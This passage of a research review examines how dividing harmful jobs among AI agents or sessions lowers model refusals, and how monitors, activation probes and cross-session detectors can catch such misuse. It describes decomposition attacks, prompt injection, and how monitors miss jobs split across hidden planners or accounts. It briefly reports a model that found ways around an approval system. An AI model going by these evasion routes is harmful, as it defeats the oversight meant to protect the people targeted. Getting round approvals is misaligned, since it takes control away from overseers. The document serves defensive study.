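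The workers did not refuse more often when the agents shared memory. In the browser hub, execution refusal was 2 per cent with either private or shared memory. In the coding hub, it fell from 31.9 per cent with private memory to 25.0 per cent with shared memory. The shared history included the planner's reasoning, which would normally make the goal fairly clear, so missing information was probably not the only reason the workers complied. The history would also have shown them that other agents had gone along with the job, but the experiment didn't test whether this influenced them.

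The effect of shared memory varied among the other models too. On browser tasks with a hub, it raised Llama 70B's harmful completion rate from 35 to 45 per cent but lowered GPT-5.4's from 3 to 1 per cent.

### Newer models

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. This table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each model completed.

| Model | One agent | Planner and two specialists |
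|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of harmful browser tasks in any design. On coding tasks, it completed none with any division of roles and 1.2 per cent in a chain. The figures for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how often a team of current models would carry out an openly harmful request. They still show that changing the design can turn a refusal into compliance with the same model and request.

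GPT-5.4 was more robust in some settings than in others. It completed 11.4 per cent of the harmful desktop tasks alone and 15.9 per cent with a planner and one worker. Its greater ability may partly explain these completions, since it could do 42 per cent of the ordinary desktop tasks alone, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-4o. The completion rate also does not measure partial harm. When GPT-5.4 ran a browser team in which the planner gave one worker a detailed plan, planning refusal fell from 93 to 61 per cent. The team completed only 3 per cent of the harmful tasks but took some harmful actions in another 25 per cent.

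*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found a similar improvement across more recent models. It tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five systems for scientific research. With GPT-5.2, one of these systems, DrugAgent, raised the share of requests that produced a harmful answer from 2 to 72 per cent, an increase of 70 percentage points. The increase was 46 points with GPT-5.5, 18 with GPT-5.6 Luna and zero with GPT-6 Luna.

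GPT-6 Luna was less secure against an automated attacker that kept rewording its requests in response to the model's answers. The attacker succeeded with 2 per cent of requests when the model worked alone, and with 8 to 30 per cent when it worked inside the five systems. Lee and colleagues do not know which part of the systems caused the changes. The systems may divide the work, but they also add instructions, tools and repeated calls to the model.

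The newer models' resistance also depends on some agent seeing the whole request. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful office and computing tasks. An agent received each task either whole or in pieces, with its context cleared after each piece. A separate language model had divided the tasks under instructions to keep every piece innocent, so no planner could refuse.

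Six of the seven models refused 88 to 96 per cent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent of the divided ones. They completed at most 2.8 per cent of the whole tasks and 43 to 68 per cent of the divided ones. If a user divides the task before it reaches the team, as people did in the GTG-1002 campaign with a framework they had built, a well-trained planner may never get the chance to refuse.

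### How much the view explains

Hagag and colleagues suggest that a team's vulnerability depends largely on how much of the goal each agent can see. They have not separated the effect of visibility from the effects of other differences between their designs. The explanation fits working agents better than planning agents.

The best evidence on workers comes from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Its 300 desktop tasks began with innocent requests, and the harm came from something the agent met or did along the way, such as a phishing email. The tasks test whether an agent notices danger, though they don't involve misuse by the user. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked alone, it acted harmfully in at least one of three attempts on 73.0 per cent of the tasks. As a worker under a GPT-5 planner, it did so on 92.7 per cent. The planner made nearly all of the team's refusals,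 before it delegated anything.

To find out why the worker refused so rarely, the researchers chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but had carried out in the team. They tested Sonnet alone again on these tasks, giving it either the original request or the planner's full list of subtasks. It acted harmfully on 27.9 per cent of the tasks with the original request and 79.1 per cent with the subtasks. Only the wording of the job had changed, so the division into subtasks must have caused most of the difference. The effect would be smaller on randomly chosen tasks, because the researchers picked tasks where it had already appeared.

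They then asked Sonnet to reconstruct the original request from the full list of subtasks. When it followed its reconstruction, it acted harmfully on 86.1 per cent of the tasks. Even with every subtask at once, Sonnet did not recover whatever had made it suspicious of the original request.

Planners' refusal rates are harder to explain this way, because a planner sees the same request whatever team it directs. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, GPT-4o refused 94 per cent of requests when it planned for one worker and 40 per cent when it planned for two specialists. The coding mesh is also hard to explain, because the researchers say its agents could see the goal, yet it refused only 33.1 per cent of requests in planning, compared with 84.4 per cent for a single agent.

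One possible cause is that a planner focuses on the next instruction. Ding and colleagues varied the size of the subtasks on 80 of their tasks. The planner refused 5 tasks when each subtask could take at most two actions, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job as one subtask. They argue that describing the whole job makes its risks apparent, whereas an instruction to type a username does not. Their argument fits the low refusal rate of a browser planner that directs specialists, but small steps can't be the full explanation, because the GPT-4o planner that gave one worker a single action at a time still refused 82 per cent of requests.

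*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a related tendency in single agents, which it calls execution-first bias. The agent thinks about how to carry out an action and neglects whether it should. Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Asked beforehand whether the harmful tasks might cause harm, the models put the probability above 99 per cent. But when they chose their own tools and did the tasks, refusal rates ranged from 16 to 78 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 39 per cent of the tasks when it chose its own tools, and 78 per cent when the software supplied the right tool for each step. The supplied tools may have given it a further clue that the tasks were harmful, but the gap suggests that planning the work takes attention away from judging it.

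What these models lacked was probably attention, although some may have recognised the harm and continued anyway.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) reports a different kind of test, in which agents could break rules to get a job done. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72.1 per cent of cases alone, 70.3 per cent in a team whose members debated decisions, and 38.5 per cent in a team under a coordinator. This order resembles the browser results, in which the hub was much worse than the mesh. But the three systems were ready-made and differed in many ways, so the cause could be something other than the coordinator.

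Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, point out that changing a team's design often alters communication, shared information, authority and oversight at once. Hagag and colleagues controlled for this better than most studies do, but their change from a hub to a chain also removed the planner. A cleaner test would keep the same agents and instructions and change only whether each worker receives the user's original request.

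Even that test would need different requests. Hagag and colleagues' harmful requests were mostly explicit, whereas the pursuer would probably describe the journey as a surprise visit. Their harmless tasks were ordinary ones that didn't closely resemble the harmful ones, so the results don't show whether a planner that refuses more pursuers would also refuse more court officers. They also tested no dedicated monitors or checks on handoffs, so their figures apply to teams that rely entirely on their own members to recognise misuse.

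## Monitors that read a whole conversation

Recognising misuse is a monitor's only task, whereas for planners and workers it is at best secondary to finishing their job. A developer can also let a monitor see more than any worker can. Most of the evidence on such monitors comes from a simpler case than a team, in which one user gives one agent a harmful job in pieces over many messages.

### What a monitor sees, when it judges and how it scores

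Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, cadence and scoring function. The view is the part of the trace the monitor reads, and the cadence is the set of messages at which it makes a judgement. The scoring function turns what the monitor reads into a suspicion score, on a scale of 1 to 10 in their tests. The monitor raises its first flag at the message where the score first reaches the threshold.

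Two monitors that read the same conversation can still behave differently. One might rate the intention behind all the tasks so far, while another rates only the agent's latest action. They can also differ in when they score. If a monitor scores only the messages that users and tools send to the agent, it can't flag a harmful action the agent announces until the next such message arrives.

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation so far at every new message needs much more compute than one that reads each message once. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages instead of 30. Asking the monitor to reason step by step adds more compute, and the benefit is doubtful. With four different prompts, step-by-step reasoning made a monitor running on Qwen3.6 27B write 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered its AUC. On Gemma 4 26B, it raised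 the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036.

### From single messages to growing conversations

In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor for divided misuse. After each new request, the monitor reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. If the pursuer sent the four subtasks to a single agent, the monitor would judge the request for a timetable together with the earlier one about the person's working life.

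Chen and colleagues tried ten models as monitors. According to Pramod and colleagues, a small model with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Mixing unrelated harmless requests into the conversation made the harmful goal harder to recognise. When Pramod and colleagues ran nine versions of the 2025 prompts on Gemma 4, the AUC on divided jobs ranged from 0.839 to 0.960. With four of the nine versions, Gemma 4 gave the highest possible score to so many harmless jobs that no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within 10 per cent.

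Anthropic made a related change to the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this pair, in some cases because an output looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the input. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the output together with the conversation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement. The rate fell by about half, although two weaknesses are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

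OpenAI came to a similar view after incidents in which one of its models found ways around an approval system while working on long tasks. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards, partly around monitoring the whole sequence of actions. Although those incidents involved the model's own conduct, a monitor that approves steps one at a time has the same weakness when the harmful purpose comes from a user.

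### The harm window

The 2025 evaluation gave a monitor full credit for flagging a harmful conversation at any point up to the request that made the goal achievable. A monitor that flagged the first request therefore received full credit, even if that request was an ordinary web search.

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 traces that also measures when a monitor raises a flag, and tested 17 monitor configurations on it. For the divided jobs, they took 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests from the 2025 work and had Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. They also made a harder version of the harmful jobs by mixing in harmless requests.

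Each harmful trace has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one trace, with messages numbered from 0 to 71, the agent drafts a deceptive email to a company's staff at message 14. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the company's financial data to the attacker. A first flag at message 14 is early, one from 25 to 68 is inside the window, and one at 71 is late. This window is unusually long, since the median for divided jobs is ten messages.

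Claude Opus 5 marked where each window opens. Its instructions excluded public-source research and drafts the agent never sends. GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked 40 of the traces and chose the same message in 27, so where a window opens is partly a matter of judgement.

These rules work better for burglary than for stalking. The pursuer's workers summarise a career, compare towns, arrange dates and plan a journey, and a strict reader might find no harmful action in this. Claude found no harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful divided jobs. In the running example, the user does the harm in person after the agents have finished, so a monitor that waits for an agent to act harmfully could respond too late.

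### When intent becomes recognisable

The table shows how four of the monitors performed on Gemma 4. The two middle columns give percentages of the harmful divided jobs, with thresholds set to flag at most 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Monitor | Divided jobs: AUC | Divided jobs: flagged | Divided jobs: first flag in window | Injected instructions: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the current message, rates the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4 | 33.4 | 0.921 |
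| Reads everything so far, rates the intention of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6 | 16.6 | 0.521 |
| Reads everything so far, rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3 | 43.3 | 0.985 |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then rates only those and the opening request | 0.953 | 93.2 | 49.5 | 0.990 |

All nine models that ran both monitors had a higher AUC, by 0.033 to 0.089, when they read the whole conversation so far and rated the intention of the tasks than when they read one message at a time. How much the monitor read affected AUC about as much as which model it used. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.941 when it read the whole conversation so far, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.935 when it read single messages.

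Single messages still revealed a lot, because an action such as sending a deceptive email looks harmful by itself. These jobs were therefore divided less thoroughly than the pursuer's, whose subtasks can be identical to the officer's.

The monitor that rated intention flagged nearly every harmful job, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 17 per cent of them. Nearly all the other first flags came too early. The figures in the table are also inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same traces that produced the results. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share inside the window was 4 per cent for the monitor that rated intention, 21 per cent for the one that read everything and rated the latest action, and 38 per cent for the one that used quotations.

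Part of this is due to how often the monitors gave scores. The monitor that rated intention also scored the user's messages, and it often flagged a request one message before the agent agreed to it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised the share inside the window from 17 to 41 per cent.

Most of the remaining early flags had a reasonable basis. The researchers examined 21 of them, from three monitors. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting a forged document or building a profile of a private person from public pages. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis in the conversation. In a separate check on 50 harmful jobs, the monitor that rated intention had an AUC of 0.885 after eight messages, though a typical trace has about 30.

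So a harmful purpose can become recognisable during the preparation, well before the agent does anything harmful. A flag on the pursuer's job is useful only if it comes that early. But harmful and harmless jobs are also most alike during preparation. The benchmark's harmless jobs are ordinary tasks with several steps. Some open with nearly the same request as a harmful job, but Pramod and colleagues do not describe them as matching it throughout. The court officer's job matches the pursuer's at every step, so a monitor with a 10 per cent false-positive rate on this benchmark might stop far more than 10 per cent of court officers.

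### Judging actions and judging content

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. Pramod and colleagues included 2,828 prompt injection traces to test whether monitors designed for divided jobs also work against this threat.

All of these traces contain a malicious instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the other 947, which count as harmless. The monitor that rated the intention of the tasks read the same sort of instruction in both groups and gave 63 per cent of the harmless traces the maximum score of 10. Its AUC was 0.521, which is close to guessing. The monitor that read the same text but rated the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985. On divided jobs, rating the action instead of the intention lowered the AUC by only 0.008.

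A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers changed one of the 2025 prompts so that the monitor also read the agent's messages and rated the agent's latest action instead of the requests. The AUC on injected instructions rose from 0.511 to 0.852 for Gemma 4 and from 0.617 to 0.987 for Qwen3.6.

Judging actions generalises better because a harmful instruction can come from a user, an email or another agent, but it does damage only if the agent acts on it. A monitor that judges the action doesn't need a separate rule for each source. Ready-made safety classifiers had some of the same trouble generalising as the monitors that judged content. Qwen3Guard, for example, scored 0.897 on divided jobs but 0.634 on injected instructions, and its list of harmful categories doesn't include an agent following a stranger's instructions.

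The injection test favours monitors that judge actions, because the harmful and harmless traces differ in the agent's response. In the pursuer's case, by contrast, the agents do the same things for the pursuer and the officer, and the difference lies in content, such as a court order in a news report. A monitor that rates the agent's action can still take the court order into account, but only if the order is in the text it reads.

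### Flags on jobs that the agent refuses

Monitors also flag many jobs that the agent is about to refuse. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful divided jobs and made three versions of each (1,644 traces), with the agent refusing at a different point in each version. In the earliest version, it refuses where the harm window would have opened, so it never does anything harmful. Everything before the refusal is identical to the original trace.

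Monitors that rated actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these early refusals on most models, at thresholds set to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless jobs. In nearly every case, they flagged the preparation before the refusal rather than the refusal itself.

The monitor that rated intention flagged 82 to 99 per cent on nine models, and on all but the smallest it gave the refusal message an average score of at least 8 out of 10. An agent that declines because the tasks look like fraud says so in its refusal, and a monitor that rates the purpose of the tasks treats this as confirmation.

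Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent does no harm, but as judgements about the user they are mostly correct, since the user did want something harmful. An operator who blocks an agent that is about to refuse prevents no harm, and reviewing the case takes time that other cases need. But a user whom one agent refuses may try again elsewhere, so the flag could still help a monitor that compares sessions.

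### Watching the planner's trace

Pramod and colleagues extend their description of monitoring to teams but don't test the extension, because each trace in their benchmark follows a single agent. In a team, every agent has its own trace. The planner takes the user's place in each worker's trace, and each worker appears in the planner's trace as an outside party that answers messages. A handoff between them appears in both traces, as a sent message in one and a received message in the other.

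In a team of agents, a monitor that reads a whole conversation may still see only part of the task, like a monitor that reads one message of a single agent's conversation. It could read the journey worker's entire trace without detecting that another worker was summarising the same person's career. But the planner's trace contains every subtask, because the planner sent them all. Pramod and colleagues therefore call it "the natural place to watch".

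Monitoring the planner also takes fairly little compute. If the planner and its four workers each have a trace of 30 messages, a monitor that rereads the planner's trace at every message reads 465 messages in total. A monitor that merges all five traces and rereads the merged trace at every message reads 11,325.

However, the planner's trace contains only what the workers send back, so a monitor reading it would miss the court order if the career worker's summary left it out. The four subtasks and the user's request might be enough to raise suspicion, but only the merged traces are sure to contain both the court order and the traveller's name.

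A company that runs the whole team can merge all the agents' traces. If it runs only some of the agents, it sees the messages they exchange with the others but not what the others do. A user might run the planner on a private computer, or on another company's model, and send out only the finished subtasks. A person can also divide the job by hand, in which case no planner's trace exists. In either case, the company that runs the workers sees only several innocent-looking conversations and has to discover that they belong together.

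### Detectors that read a model's activations

Unlike the monitors described so far, which read text, some monitors read activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes each token. A small classifier trained on these numbers is called a probe. Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google now uses with its Gemini models. The simplest probe scores each token by a weighted sum of the model's activations at that token, then averages the scores over the whole prompt. This fails when a long prompt contains a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens score 1 and the other 99,900 score 0, the average is only 0.001.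 In very long prompts, this probe missed 99 per cent of attacks. A better design averages the scores over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which is 1 in this example. It missed 3 per cent of attacks in very long prompts.

The better probe was about as accurate overall as a monitor that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 per cent to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

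The probe was weaker on conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several turns, which are the test cases most similar to divided misuse. It missed 26 per cent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 per cent. On short attacks, both missed 9 per cent. But Gemini also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless conversations about security that developed in a similar way, compared with 11 per cent for the probe.

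Kramár and colleagues tested only what users send to the model, and did not study flags raised partway through an agent's work. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe scores every token in an agent's trace using information carried forward from earlier tokens. They trained it on more than a million passages, each labelled harmful or harmless on its own, so a refusal counts as harmless even right after a harmful request.

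With thresholds meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless traces, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, and Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had specialised training, while Kimi K3 had only instructions. On single requests outside a longer trace, the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

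When Alfano and colleagues instead gave each whole trace one label, the probe became better at telling harmful traces from harmless ones but worse at finding the harmful passage. Monitors that read text also had a high AUC on the harm window but badly timed flags.

The activations from an agent's original run seem to add little information that is missing from the text, such as a suspicion that the agent never writes down. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained some monitors on activations from a model's original run, and others on activations from a rerun in which they had paraphrased the text, changed its format or added an instruction. All the monitors had to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed the model's original answer. Access to the original activations improved the AUC by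 at most 0.014 over the best of the reruns. The tests used four medium-sized models and questions with two possible answers, so the results may not apply to long jobs, but they suggest that a probe's main advantages are that it is fast and needs little compute.

A probe can't find a fact that is missing from the agent's context. A model computes its activations from the tokens it has read. If the pursuer's journey worker and the officer's receive the same text, their activations will also be the same, apart from chance differences in what each worker goes on to write, so every probe will score the two alike. The model may have learned a great deal about stalking in training, but its training contained nothing about this user.

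A probe might help more when a worker has the evidence but fails to consider it. If the career worker reads the court order while reasoning only about job titles, its activations may still reflect the threat. None of these studies tested this on a job divided among agents. Even if it worked, probes on the five agents would produce five separate series of scores, and combining those scores would not bring the court order and the traveller's name together.

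This limit matters because companies increasingly use probes to decide what other monitors examine. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI now runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token it generates, and sends anything unusual to automated investigators that study the model's reasoning and tool use. Cunningham and colleagues' final system also uses a probe to screen all traffic, and a more compute-intensive stage checks what the probe flags. That system flagged only 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and in 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a method that defeated it on all eight target questions. But if the first stage is a probe on each worker and every worker's context looks innocent, the pursuer's job never reaches the investigator that could have connected its parts.

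## Monitors that compare many sessions and accounts

A user can keep the planner on a private computer and send out only the subtasks, perhaps from separate accounts. The company that runs the workers then has to find the records of those subtasks among those of all its other customers before anyone can judge what the subtasks would accomplish together.

A stateful monitor is designed for this problem. It keeps evidence from earlier messages, sessions or accounts and uses it in later judgements.

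### When only the workers are visible

Brown and colleagues built a team with a hidden planner to test monitors against it. The planner ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone with suitable hardware can run privately. It split hacking exercises into narrow subtasks for workers running on the stronger GPT-5.2. Each worker started with a fresh context and wasn't told the overall aim. On ten hard exercises, the planner solved none alone and about 37 per cent with its workers, so a hidden planner needn't be very capable. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught nearly all the jobs that were divided within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those the planner divided among workers.

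Separating the parts of a harmful job also makes models more likely to help. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful jobs and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the job required. On average, 18.7 per cent of attempts succeeded when the whole job came in one message, 26 per cent when it came over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each part went to a new agent. Two of the models, including GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

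In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 600 harmful aims into innocent-looking questions and put the questions to eight models. The models refused 3 per cent of the questions outright and partly refused another 7 per cent. In the two model families tested at several sizes, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful for the harmful aim when combined, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

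Criminals already divide their work. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, recovered from attackers' computers. The clearest example was Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit with more than a dozen agents in different roles, none of which had the full objective.

### How weak clues add up

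Suppose the odds that a user's activity is part of a harmful campaign are 1 to 10,000. A monitor then finds a clue that is three times as common in harmful activity as in harmless activity. By Bayes' rule, the clue triples the odds. If further clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more or less likely once we know whether the activity is harmful, each of them triples the odds again:

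odds after *n* clues = 3ⁿ / 10,000

The probability of harm is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Clues | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 to 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 10,000 | 18% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 10,000 | 86% |

An operator who acted on one such clue would act against more than 3,000 harmless users for every harmful one. With ten equally weak clues, the chance that the activity is harmless falls to about one in seven.

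The calculation goes wrong if the clues are not independent. If a user asks the same question in ten sessions, the monitor has only one clue and the probability is still 0.03 per cent, but a monitor that triples the odds each time will report 86 per cent. Less obvious repeats cause smaller errors. Someone who has booked a train to a town is likely to book a hotel there too, so the second booking adds little evidence.

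Grouping sessions wrongly can do just as much damage. If ten strangers each have one session that contains a clue, each has a probability of 0.03 per cent, but a monitor that mistakes them for one person will again report 86 per cent. If one harmless session in ten contains the clue, a large service with a million harmless sessions will have 100,000 that do, so a monitor that groups sessions because they look suspicious can always find ten. It needs another reason to think that they belong together, such as a shared payment card.

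Failing to group related sessions has the opposite effect. If one person's ten clues are spread evenly over five accounts that nobody connects, each account has two clues and a probability of 0.09 per cent.

Even with correct grouping, the monitor can't tell the pursuer from the court officer if both produce the same clues. If the two kinds of job are equally common, the probability of harm can't exceed 50 per cent, however many clues the monitor collects.

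### How one stateful monitor works

Brown and colleagues' monitor collects clues across accounts while users wait for their replies. When a request arrives, an ordinary monitor reads it with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. If the score is high enough, the system refuses the request at once.

Otherwise, software turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It scores the embedding against the centre of each existing cluster of conversations by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding up the results. If the highest score is below a set threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster. If not, it joins the cluster with the highest score and shifts that cluster's centre slightly.

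Each cluster stores its suspicious conversations, regardless of which accounts they came from. The software removes duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion score.

A second judge, a language model that reads several conversations together, runs under two conditions. One is that the current request looks suspicious, but not enough for immediate refusal. The other is that the cluster has accumulated enough evidence: its *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold, and *k* earlier conversations each score above a minimum. For example, if *k* is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4, three conversations with scores of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 add up to 1.65 and trigger a review, although none would have done so alone.

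The judge then reads the cluster's most suspicious entries, each labelled with its session and score, and allows or refuses the current request. The judge is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and never to follow instructions that appear in the conversations, since a suspect may have written them.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so adding up suspicion scores is a rough version of the calculation with ten clues. Removing duplicates partly guards against counting one clue twice. It works by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text, which normally match only if the texts are identical, so a reworded repeat would still count as new evidence.

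### Why most users notice no delay

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*

The first term is the compute needed for the ordinary monitor's score, and it doesn't depend on how much other traffic there is. In the second, *d* is the number of values in an embedding and *M* is the number of clusters, so *dM* is the compute for comparing the request with every cluster centre, and *M* log *M* is the compute for sorting the results. In the last term, *C* is the compute the second judge uses, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to that judge and 0 otherwise.

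Comparing each request with clusters takes less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Suppose a company has a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 values. Comparing a new request with the clusters takes 2 million multiplications. Comparing it with every conversation would take a billion, and regrouping all the conversations from scratch would take about a million billion.

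The second judge is much slower, but few requests reach it. In the tests, about 99 per cent of requests took about as long as with an ordinary monitor, and the judge delayed mainly the remaining 1 per cent. If a review took three seconds and 1 per cent of requests needed one, the average delay would be 0.03 seconds, but a few users would wait the full three seconds.

### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 divided hacking jobs among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. The monitor could see the workers but not the planner. The table compares this monitor with a standard one that judged each conversation separately. Recall is measured per campaign, and the false-positive rate per harmless conversation.

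| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times the harmful | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times the harmful | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times the harmful | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

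Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for all their judgements, so the stateful monitor's advantage came from the additional evidence and the way it was organised. It also caught campaigns sooner. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, its more sensitive setting reduced one measure of the time to detection from 37.2 harmful turns to 25.4.

The researchers write that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but the figures show more clearly that detection gets harder for both monitors. With ten times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor reached about 85 per cent recall at a false-positive rate of around 3 per cent. With a hundred times as much, the false-positive rate for the same recall rose to 4.3 per cent.

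Even the lowest rate in the table, 1.47 per cent, would be hard for a company to accept. One of the streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, and that rate means refusals in about 400 of the harmless ones. At the same rate, a service with ten million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 147,000 of them.

The test traffic was mostly ordinary programming and browsing, with little harmless activity that looked harmful. The rules also treated every hacking exercise as forbidden, a policy that can block legitimate defensive work, according to the judge's own instructions. The false-positive rate for professional security testers could therefore be far higher than the rate in the table.

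### What two months of attacks changed

Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts across 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response to two faults.

Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review because no single cluster had gathered enough evidence. The final version assigns each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates, ranks the remaining entries and shows the judge only the most suspicious ones.

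The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, in which someone tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people reuse variants of the same attempt across accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but levelled off after a few thousand tokens.

Brown and colleagues say that the problem is not solved and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a job. Some of them had worked on an earlier stateful monitor, described in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), that attackers could often evade by dividing a job into parts.

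### Grouping by topic, purpose or capability

Clustering requests by meaning suits hacking jobs because their parts are often similar. But the pursuer's four requests are about a career, several towns, a timetable and a journey. An embedding based on topic would probably put them in four clusters, each full of other people's harmless requests.

Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to put requests close together if they serve the same job, even when their topics differ. For example, someone selling fake concert tickets might ask about printing images at home and about resale websites. Given one request from a job, the model returned 76.6 per cent of the others in its first ten results. The best general-purpose model, more than 25 times as large, returned 71.9 per cent. When the researchers reworded the requests, the figures fell to 64.9 and 58.8 per cent.

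They then showed a language model each reworded request along with its nearest neighbours and asked whether the underlying job was harmful. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, recall rose from 49.5 per cent with one neighbour to 76.5 per cent with five, while precision stayed above 90 per cent.

A large volume of unrelated traffic reduced accuracy only slightly. Among 50,000 requests from real users, the model's top result came from the right job 95.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 77.2 per cent when each request had five close lookalikes from other jobs. With 24 competing jobs also added, the five embedding models compared found the right match for 88 to 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 51 to 62 per cent of harmful ones. In the running example, the requests most similar to the pursuer's are the officer's, so a better embedding could easily combine the two people's records.

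Isak and Dressman avoid the problem of matching by topic. Their monitor, Magnet, groups sessions by user ID and records what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that a type of harmful job requires. A language model then reads the agents' output from each session and marks each component 1 if present and 0 if absent. Magnet counts a component as obtained if any session has produced it. If a job has four components and three sessions score 1000, 0010 and 1000, the combined record is 1010, or two of the four components. The third session adds nothing because it repeats the first, so Magnet also solves the problem of repeated clues.

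Magnet's recall on 336 test cases was 75.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for a monitor that judged each session separately and 72.0 per cent for one that judged the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, the 20-message monitor's recall fell from 59 to 43 per cent because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 per cent.

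Magnet detects only the types of job that experts have listed, and it was tested on just two. It ignores the reasons users give for their requests, because users can lie. In the running example, experts might list a person's background, location, routine and a route to reach them. The pursuer and the officer would both obtain all four, and Magnet would disregard the officer's lawful purpose.

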